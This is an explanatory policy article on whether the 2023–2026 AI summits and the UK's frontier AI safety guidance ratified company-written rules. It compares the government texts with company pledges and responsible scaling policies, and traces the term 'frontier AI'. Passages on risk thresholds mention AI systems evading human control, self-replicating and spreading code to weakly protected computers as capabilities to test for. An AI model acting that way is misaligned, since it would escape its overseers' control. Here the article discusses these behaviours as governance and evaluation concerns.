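# Did the AI summits endorse industry self-regulation instead of imposing rules?

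## What did the AI summits produce, and what would show that industry captured them?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. The early meetings focused on "frontier AI", which in the summit texts means general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models. The later ones also covered subjects such as jobs, culture and access to the technology.

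The four summits produced statements by governments and promises by companies, but no treaty or law. Critics have argued since before the first summit opened that the companies were in effect writing their own rules. Some call this regulatory capture, a term from economics and political science for an industry's success in shaping public rules to serve its own interests.

| Summit | Date | Host | Main government text | Main company text |
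|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | Voluntary agreement with governments on safety testing |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Seoul Declaration | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, first agreed by 16 companies |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | Safety frameworks due under the Seoul commitments |
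| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments |

Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley declaration, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023), and more than 90 countries and international organisations later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that the New Delhi principles are voluntary, as are the company pledges that the Indian government announced alongside the declaration.

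These kinds of text differ in what happens when someone ignores them. In a declaration, governments state shared views and intentions, and a government that later does something else may be embarrassed but will not lose a court case over it. Guidance is a government's advice on good practice, which companies are free to ignore. An example is the UK's Emerging Processes paper of October 2023, an overview of safety practices for frontier AI companies. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires and no authority can enforce as such, though a consumer regulator might still pursue the company for misleading its customers. A law binds whoever falls under it, and a regulator or court can impose penalties for a breach. The European Union's AI Act is a law, but none of the texts in the table are.

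### The critics' case

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO signed, as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories objected to a closed-door event about speculative dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for harms already under way, such as algorithms firing workers and lenders profiling applicants by postcode. They wrote before the summit had published anything, so their complaint about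 access and agenda is not evidence about the content of its texts.

Some civil society groups were admitted to the summit, and twelve signatories from these groups issued a statement there. They included the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, its nearest British counterpart. In AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation* (2023), the signatories asked for enforceable mandates in place of self-regulation: independent testing at every stage of development and use, legal liability when things go wrong, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They wrote that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework".

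Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, said the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit in many ways reflected "a complete industry capture of this conversation" (AI Now Institute, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, 2023). On the second day, Kak told the leaders and executives there that they risked entrenching a handful of private actors (Kak, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023).

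Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, made the same argument in the Guardian later that month. Open Markets Institute's *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth* (2023) reproduces the opening of their article, and the full version appeared as European Policy Centre's *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech* (2023). They found the declaration vague and the testing agreement "entirely voluntary". They also thought the emphasis on frontier models was itself harmful, because it gave the few companies able to build such models a privileged position in the debate over regulation. They said those companies were promoting the idea that society is safe only if the companies keep exclusive control of the technology. Riekeles and von Thun wanted competition authorities to break up anti-competitive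 deals between large technology firms and AI start-ups, and they proposed fiduciary duties for model providers, meaning a legal obligation to act in other people's interest.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, criticised the companies for a different reason. He thinks that advanced AI may well kill everyone and that development should stop. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) criticised "responsible scaling policies", documents in which companies set out what safeguards they will add as their models grow more capable. They argued that such policies "safety-wash" continued development by making it look as if there were an acceptable way to go on. They did not discuss the summit, so their criticism applies directly to the documents that companies brought into the summit process, and only indirectly to the governments that welcomed those documents. In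 *Taking control*, written for Control AI, a campaign with ties to Conjecture, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments "inappropriate and insufficient". They proposed a multinational consortium for advanced AI and a global cap on the computing power used in training.

The critics agree that the rules should be binding but disagree about much else. The signatories of the open letter saw talk of extinction as a distraction that suited the industry, while Leahy saw the risk of extinction as the whole reason voluntary promises were not enough. An agenda that satisfied one camp would have looked captured to the other, so the agenda alone is a poor test of capture. Their shared complaint, that governments lent their authority to rules that companies had written and could ignore, is easier to check.

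Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) later gathered more systematic evidence in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 articles published around the time of four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and what they call elusion of law, meaning violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The count measures how often accounts of such conduct appear in the coverage. It doesn't show whether that conduct weakened any particular summit text. The dataset also combines the three summits with lobbying over the EU AI Act, a binding law where companies had far more to lose.

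### The organisers' defence

Sunak had answered the central objection in a speech on 26 October 2023. He argued that governments should not rush to regulate because they could hardly write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He agreed that companies should not mark their own homework, and said a government body, the AI Safety Institute, would test models itself. After the summit, he claimed that its agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", as Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

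Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the defence in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written shortly before the Paris meeting. They argue that informality was a strength because governments could convene every few months without first negotiating a charter, and each summit served as a deadline for promises made at the previous one. At Seoul, for example, governments got companies to agree to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. Velasco and colleagues add that attention from heads of government gave safety teams inside the companies more influence, and that later instruments, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, built on the summit commitments.

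The memo is largely an insiders' account. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it, two of its thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, and it recommends giving leading AI companies a place in the core track of future summits. It offers little measurement of the effects it credits to the summits, but its account can be tested. If voluntary promises are a quick first step, companies should keep them and firmer rules should follow.

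The AI Now signatories replied that ignorance about future models is no reason to hold back on regulating present ones, when there is a decade of evidence about discrimination, security lapses and privacy harms. That argument is strong for the systems they had in mind, but it does less to settle what a law on frontier risks should have said in November 2023.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture starts with the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes the line to argue against new technology law in general, as others have long done. Stigler's own examples were state weight limits on trucks and occupational licences. In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a broad sense of capture, which is any process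 by which special interests affect what the state does, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The summits fit only the broad sense, because no agency with power over the companies was there to be manipulated. That is a problem, because the broad sense covers nearly all lobbying.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a stricter definition. Capture, for them, is the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

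- give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Showing that industry had a motive to capture the summits, or benefited from them, would not prove that it captured them. Almost any rule benefits someone, and an industry may gain from a rule by accident, through official error, or because the rule is a good one. Carpenter and Moss use a letter from 1892 to illustrate the temptation to infer capture from such evidence. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulator of the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied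 "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested lawyer expected the commission to become useful to the railways, not that the commission did so. Similarly, a pleased remark by an AI executive after a summit would not prove that industry had captured it.

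Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two kinds of capture. In **entry-barrier capture**, which was Stigler's subject, established companies obtain rules, such as licences, that keep competitors out. In **corrosive capture**, an industry keeps rules weak, late or absent, and so avoids the burden of complying with them. Evidence for one can count against the other, because a company that secures a demanding licence has not kept regulation away. Most of the critics above allege the corrosive kind. Others, many of them developers and supporters of openly published models, feared in the same weeks that safety rules would hand the market to the largest firms. Platformer replied to them that not every safety rule is regulatory capture. Kak's warning covers both kinds, since it includes an industry that sets the tone and regulation "that further entrenches industry interests".

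The charge of corrosive capture is difficult to apply to the summits. Carpenter and Moss call a rule corroded when it is weaker than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. In November 2023 the UK had no statute on frontier AI to weaken. A critic must therefore argue from the public interest, and explain what a better text would have contained and why governments could have agreed to it.

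Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce a rule's public benefit but the public is still better off than with no rule, and they suspect that weak capture is common. A summit text could be weakly captured and still be better than no text.

### What policy experts observed

Influence on AI policy mostly happens in private, and the closest study of it relies on observers' accounts. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American civil society organisations, three with people at European ones and one with an expert at a British think tank. No one who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time took part.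 The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

Experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider at all, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13, the influence of industry money and computing power on academic research in 10, and the management of information, chiefly withholding it, in nine. In an example that bears directly on the summits, several experts worried that company documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting need not be harmful and that self-regulation can often do good.

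Most of the experts interviewed feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the other kind of capture, the use of AI policy against competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured, perhaps partly because they had no common standard to judge it by. When asked what regulation should achieve, they named 14 goals, and only the prevention of harm came up in a large majority of interviews.

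The study is good evidence of which channels informed observers were watching in early 2024, and of their reluctance to call the result capture. Its counts show how many interviews raised a channel, but they don't measure how much effect that channel had. The questions were about American policy, and the interviews took place months before the Seoul summit. A table of influence mechanisms also encourages people to find examples of them.

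*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities, charities and others sent to US federal agencies. In comments of equal length, companies supplied less evidence than other groups did. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information, in which companies flood agencies with technical evidence. This leaves open what companies achieve in meetings that have no public record.

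### Four tests

There are few public records of who asked for what at the summits, but the texts they produced can be compared with what companies were already doing. The comparison uses four tests.

- **Provenance:** had companies already done or promised this before governments endorsed it?
- **Addition:** what did governments add, such as a new duty, a deadline or a wider group of companies?
- **Force:** who checks whether a company complies, and what follows if it does not?
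- **Advantage:** who gained from the text, and against whom?

Suppose that a company already tests its models for help with building weapons. At a summit it promises to go on doing so, and governments publish the promise without a further requirement or an inspector. The content came from the company, governments added nothing, and a breach has no consequence beyond embarrassment. That is ratification: a government's public endorsement of rules that companies had already written or adopted, with little added. (The word has nothing to do here with the approval of treaties.)

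It is fair to criticise ratification, but it could have happened for several reasons. Officials who knew less than the engineers may have borrowed the best practice they could find. They may have hoped that a public list would push careless companies to copy careful ones. A government may have wanted to avoid binding rules for its own reasons, such as attracting investment, in which case the industry got what it wanted without having to ask for it. The facts meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture only if companies worked to obtain a weaker text than officials would otherwise have adopted, at the public's expense. Evidence of that would include drafts that became weaker after a meeting, lobbying records, or testimony from the negotiators. The Advantage test helps show where to look for this evidence, but a gain for AI companies does not prove capture, just as it did not for the railways.

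Even an enforceable text could reflect industry capture. A former congressional staffer, one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, because they would face no new costs while their competitors had to catch up. Such a rule would have the same origin as the weapons-testing promise, but if it were backed by inspections and fines, it would point to entry-barrier capture instead of corrosive capture.

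## How much of the UK's 2023 safety guidance came from the companies?

On 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit opened, the British government published two pages with the same main title, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The one subtitled "companies AI safety policies" is mostly links to policies that seven AI companies had written about themselves. The other, the Emerging Processes paper, is much longer and has no subtitle. In it, officials described what a good safety policy might contain.

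The companies wrote their own safety policies, so the charge that governments endorsed the industry's rules depends on where the UK's guidance came from. Most of the guidance's headings matched promises that companies had already made. Many of the detailed practices under those headings went further than the promises, but the government required none of them.

### The companies' replies

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, asked the companies in September to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI replied. The UK government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, counts six companies because it leaves out Inflection, a chatbot start-up. The summit's website, archived as the UK government's *Policy Updates*, lists all seven, each with a link under nine headings.

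Those headings came from officials. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* describes them as nine areas outlined by the government, and adds that the company had already sent its answers in a letter of 5 October. The companies were therefore answering under headings that the government had drawn up at least three weeks before it published its own paper. They may still have influenced the choice of headings. Formal talks with other countries and with frontier AI companies had begun on 4 September, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2023), a site that republishes parliamentary records.

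### Counting the nine processes

Officials wrote that many leading companies had committed to six of the nine processes in July 2023, and that the government was suggesting two more. They listed the remaining process, responsible capability scaling, first and called it an emerging framework.

The July promises are the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration. The same seven companies later replied to Donelan, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. They compare with the British list as follows.

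| British process, October 2023 | Practices listed | Closest company commitment, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | None |
| Model evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) | 4 | Internal and external red-teaming |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Sharing information with companies and governments; public reports on new models |
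| Security controls | 8 | Protecting unreleased models against hackers and insiders |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Watermarks or similar marks on audio and images |
| Research on risks | 4 | Research on societal risks |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | None |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | None |

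Seven of the eight American commitments fit under six British headings, with those on sharing information and on public reporting under the same one. The eighth, a promise to develop frontier AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, has no British counterpart. Companies had strong commercial reasons to develop such AI anyway. The six older headings contain 25 of the 42 practices, or about 60 per cent.

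That figure is a fair first estimate of how much the companies had already agreed to in outline, but it overstates how much they wrote, because the July commitments came out of talks with a government. The Associated Press report in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) described them as safeguards "brokered by" the Biden administration. The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The published text doesn't show which side proposed which promise.

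The companies' promises and the UK guidance could also differ greatly under the same heading. On information sharing, the companies had promised in July to set up or join a forum for exchanging information, and to publish a report with each significant new model. British officials described a much more intrusive process. A company would tell the authorities about a model before training it, including how much computing power it planned to use and where, and would explain why the training run was safe enough to start. It would also report important changes during training, as well as any security incidents and near misses.

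The gap is similar for outside testing. The companies had promised external red-teaming that drew on independent experts. The British paper suggests that independent evaluators should examine models before release, with enough time, freedom to discuss most of their results, and access to versions without safety features.

On watermarks, however, the government asked for less than the companies had already promised. They had agreed to develop watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, and tools to recognise their own systems' output. The government suggested only that companies research such techniques, though it included text as well.

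The two texts also differ in scope. The July commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The British definition of frontier AI also includes models that match the most advanced ones.

The first of the two processes that the government added was partly familiar. In September, Anthropic (2023) reported in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it already used software to detect harmful requests and answers and had rules on acceptable use. The second, auditing the data that goes into a model, was a bigger step. Officials suggested that companies search their training data for material such as weapons information, consider removing what they found, and let outsiders examine the data too.

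### Where responsible capability scaling came from

Responsible capability scaling is the government's name for planning safeguards in advance, as companies do in the responsible scaling policies that Leahy and Alfour criticised. METR, a non-profit group that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, gave an example in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). If a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, its developer would need to stop users from getting that help and prevent anyone from stealing the model. A developer that could not control its users would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to stop building models with such abilities until its security improved.

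METR credited much of the idea to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals. METR thought a good policy needed five components: limits, protections, evaluation, a planned response and accountability. Five of the seven practices the British government listed under this heading closely match these components. The other two are adapting safeguards to each stage of a model's release, and sharing details of risk assessments with governments and other companies. The government thanked the Alignment Research Center for contributing to the paper, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

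Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation. It said it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the ARC Evals framework, but it also credited emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to Donelan, that it was "heartened" that the British government had advocated the approach. Officials must therefore have been promoting it by early October, and perhaps before Anthropic published its policy.

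Anthropic's policy was one source for this part of the guidance, but the government did not simply copy it out. The policy was the first full example of the framework, and officials had it for more than a month. However, a non-profit group developed the framework, gave Anthropic what the company called substantial advice, and belonged to an organisation that helped with the government's paper.

METR had designed these policies for cautious companies to adopt on their own, rather than "for policymakers". It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation. It rewrote the paragraph containing these statements on 26 October, the day before the British paper came out, because readers worried that it seemed to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation. The British government made the policies the first item in its official guidance, although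 METR considered them an initial step for companies.

Capability scaling, which the government's press release said several companies were "already putting into action", was not common practice in the industry either. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, an assessment by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues for a Cambridge research centre, published four days later, found that only Anthropic had published a policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished one. The practice later spread, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies by December 2025.

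### Anthropic's policy beside the guidance

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorts models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories. The company placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic offered only early thoughts on ASL-4.

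| What the British government suggested | What Anthropic had adopted | Which went further |
|---|---|---|
| Define risk thresholds by tests on whose results different observers would agree | A numerical test for autonomy, but only a general description for misuse | The government, on misuse |
| Set cautious thresholds, so that a model does not overshoot them | Regular testing during training, with a stated safety margin | Anthropic |
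| Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold and the agreed safeguards are missing | A commitment to pause, and to manage its finances so that it can afford to | Anthropic |
| Tell the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before release | No such notice | The government |
| Include ways for outsiders to verify that the company follows its policy | External audits, but only in its early thoughts on ASL-4 | The government |
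| Make named people accountable, perhaps with approval by the board | Board approval for changes, and an officer who reports to the board every quarter | Roughly equal |

Anthropic's test for autonomy shows how concrete a threshold could be. The company listed five sample tasks, such as writing a simple program that spreads by itself to badly protected computers. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and it reaches the threshold if it passes half the tasks.

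Anthropic also gave figures for its safety margin. It promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power behind a model that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. Because that margin is wider than the gap between tests, a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. The British paper recommends a similar margin but doesn't suggest a size.

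Anthropic's policy has no equivalent to the British suggestion that a company notify the authorities whenever a model meets a threshold, though it does provide for contact with them in some serious situations. For models at ASL-3, Anthropic promised to work with law enforcement or national security agencies in the worst cases of attempted catastrophic misuse. It could also imagine loosening its own restrictions if, for example, a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and it would consult governments before doing so.

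Overall, Anthropic's policy went further than the government's guidance on what the company would do internally, but less far on what outsiders should be able to learn. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two texts in more depth and reached much the same result. The four worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, and judged Anthropic's policy against the British practices that they considered essential for preventing catastrophe. They praised the commitment to pause and wanted other companies to copy it. They also wanted Anthropic to say when it would alert governments, and to bring in external checks at ASL-3 instead of ASL-4.

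They also thought its thresholds were too vague and probably too high. In other industries, the most risk that regulators accept for accidents killing a thousand people or more ranges from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion. Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse was that AI had become the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. On one estimate, the yearly risk of a biological attack on that scale without AI is already above 1 per cent, so AI could pose a hundred times the highest accepted risk before it crossed the line. That criticism applies to the British guidance as well, because officials asked for testable thresholds and left every number to the companies. (The comparison concerns version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic (2026) had reached version 3.0 by February 2026.)

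### How the published policies scored

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked all the replies except Inflection's against the government's list. Fifteen researchers took part, including academics from Oxford and Cambridge, forecasters and specialists in AI regulation. They gave each company two points for each of the 42 practices its policy clearly met, one for each it perhaps met and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned or checked each score.

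| Company | Score | Main weakness the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data, because it seems to have read the question as being about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting, with no commitment to outside audits |
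| Meta | 48% | Security of its models, and prevention of misuse |

The percentages are shares of the available points, not of the practices met. A company judged to have perhaps met every practice would have scored 50 per cent. Each practice counted equally, so doing some safety research earned as much as letting outsiders audit the training data. All six companies received a passing mark for safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded that practice too loosely. The reviewers spent a few days marking what the companies had written about themselves and did not check whether it was true.

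Even so, the scores suggest that officials did more than write down what the companies were already doing. If that were all they had done, companies replying under the same nine headings should have come close to full marks. None of the six met the guidance on inviting outsiders to assess training data or on preparing to withdraw a model quickly in response to serious misuse, and none did particularly well on sharing information with governments. The shortfalls on training data and misuse fall under the two headings that the government had added.

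Meta's score is low because it releases some of its models for anyone to download, while the government's section on misuse concentrates on models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and cut off users. Officials acknowledged that developers of open models cannot use many of the listed measures.

### What the government asked companies to do with the list

The government repeatedly told companies that they were free to ignore the paper. It said it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and wrote that they would be "best placed to determine" which practices applied to them. It set no deadline for reporting progress.

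Even the advice about informing governments did not specify which bodies to inform. Officials explained that they used "relevant government authorities" to refer to bodies that might not exist yet. Rishi Sunak had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute only the day before.

Two critics who wrote that week thought the guidance left companies to judge their own safety. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) found most of the government's requests fine but independent risk assessments "glaringly missing", and considered no company's policy close to adequate. The other, Stilgoe, argued in *Figuring on Biggering* that proposals for responsible capability scaling could not be trusted to produce an honest assessment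 of risk. MIRI's criticism is too broad, because the guidance does recommend outside evaluators and mentions independent audits. But under the guidance the company still assesses the overall risk, chooses the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached one.

It is harder to establish whether the companies weakened the paper. The government thanked ten organisations and groups of academics for their help, none of them AI companies. They included the RAND Corporation, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which joined the call at Bletchley for enforceable rules a few days later. But officials also disclosed that they had shared the paper with the companies before publication. They did not say how the companies replied or whether the paper changed as a result.

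The demanding practices that remained in the guidance show that the companies did not simply dictate the text. They are weaker evidence that the government resisted the industry, because a company has little reason to fight a suggestion it can decline. The argument over external audits or notice before training would have become serious only if officials had proposed to require them.

Donelan chaired a discussion at Bletchley on 1 November about what developers should do to scale responsibly. The summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) is firmer than anything in the Emerging Processes paper. It describes company policies as "just the baseline", which "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". It adds that companies must improve their policies within months, not years, and that trusted outside bodies such as the new safety institutes will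 have to provide standard tests. But the government published the summary as chair of the summit and noted that it was not a UK policy document, so it did not commit Donelan's department to regulating companies.

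## Who defined "frontier AI", and whom does the definition cover?

The British government wrote its guidance for developers of "frontier AI", so the definition of that term determined which companies the guidance covered. AI company employees helped write the early definitions. The definition the government adopted in October 2023 closely resembles one that four companies published that July, although officials widened it.

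### How the term reached Bletchley

Jack Stilgoe, the critic of capability scaling, took part in the summit. In October 2023 he complained that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the government had let the industry set the agenda, according to *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post on the term's history. The claim about OpenAI is too simple. Sanders and Schneier trace the phrase back as far as 2018 in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defined the term in May 2023 and proposed testing models for abilities such as hacking and weapons design. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

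They defined the frontier "loosely", as models that are about as capable as the best existing ones, or more so, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They reasoned that more capable models can do more kinds of harm, and that researchers understand new kinds of model less well.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed frontier AI as a category for regulation. Seven of its 24 authors had also worked on the May paper. Eight of the 24 listed a post at an AI developer: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere's research lab. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the rest came from universities and think tanks. Markus Anderljung, for example, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. According to a note on the first page,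 the authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and their employers had not endorsed any.

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. Their examples of danger included helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control. They didn't think any model then in use had reached that level, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

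Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough, and they discussed compulsory reporting, enforcement powers and licences. They also warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that officials who relied on private expertise could end up with rules biased towards the industry. Company employees had put their names to a paper that discussed stronger measures than any summit adopted. The paper is therefore poor evidence for corrosive capture. It fits a suspicion of entry-barrier capture better, although Anderljung and colleagues raised that danger themselves.

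Two other definitions appeared the same month. The White House commitments were limited to models better than any then on the market. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a think tank two of whose people co-wrote Anderljung's paper, pointed out that this limit apparently left out more specialised systems too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as ones that surpass the best in existence, and limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy them. It also repeated, almost word for word, the White House text's examples of problems that AI might help with, such as early cancer detection.

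The British government followed the change in vocabulary in September, when it renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce it had set up earlier in the year the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name was narrower, since most foundation models are far from the frontier. In October, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official introduction to the meeting, gave the definition that the summit would use. Officials wrote that it built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", whom they did not name. The Seoul commitments kept the British wording with one small change, as a quotation in Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) shows.

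| Text | Date | Which models count | Does the definition mention danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | Those "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", if they also differ from other models | No |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | "Highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" | Yes |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | No |
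| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | No |
| British summit definition | October 2023 | General-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | No |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | The same, with "the most advanced models" instead of "today's most advanced models" | No |

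The Forum's definition is the most likely source of the British one. Both compare a model with the capabilities "present in" the most advanced models, and both say it must be able to "perform a wide variety of tasks". Officials replaced "large-scale machine-learning models" with "highly capable general-purpose AI models", which sounds more like Anderljung's paper.

The UK government also added "match or". The Forum's wording covered only models that exceeded every existing one, which excluded products its founders were already selling. The British wording included them, and the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. This was the government's main change to a definition whose phrasing came mostly from the companies.

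### What changed when "dangerous capabilities" dropped out

Some of Anderljung's co-authors made a respectable case for leaving danger out of the definition. If a rule covers only dangerous models, someone has to judge whether a model is dangerous before knowing whether the rule applies. These co-authors preferred to cover any development that pushes the limits of what AI can do.

The disadvantage is that the definition is no longer tied to danger, which was the reason for having one. It covers a record-breaking model even if that model is harmless, and stops covering a dangerous model once enough others have overtaken it. Anderljung and colleagues had planned for the second case. They expected regulators to learn over time which capabilities were dangerous, and then to cover any training likely to produce them, "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance".

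The British government went further than Anderljung and colleagues in another respect, by putting a few narrow systems with potentially dangerous capabilities on the summit's agenda, though it kept them out of the definition of frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues had excluded narrow models, such as a system that designs only toxic chemicals, because they thought more targeted laws would suit such models better.

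### Frontier compared with what?

Every definition in the table except Anderljung's is relative. Whether a model counts as frontier AI depends on how good other models are when the comparison is made.

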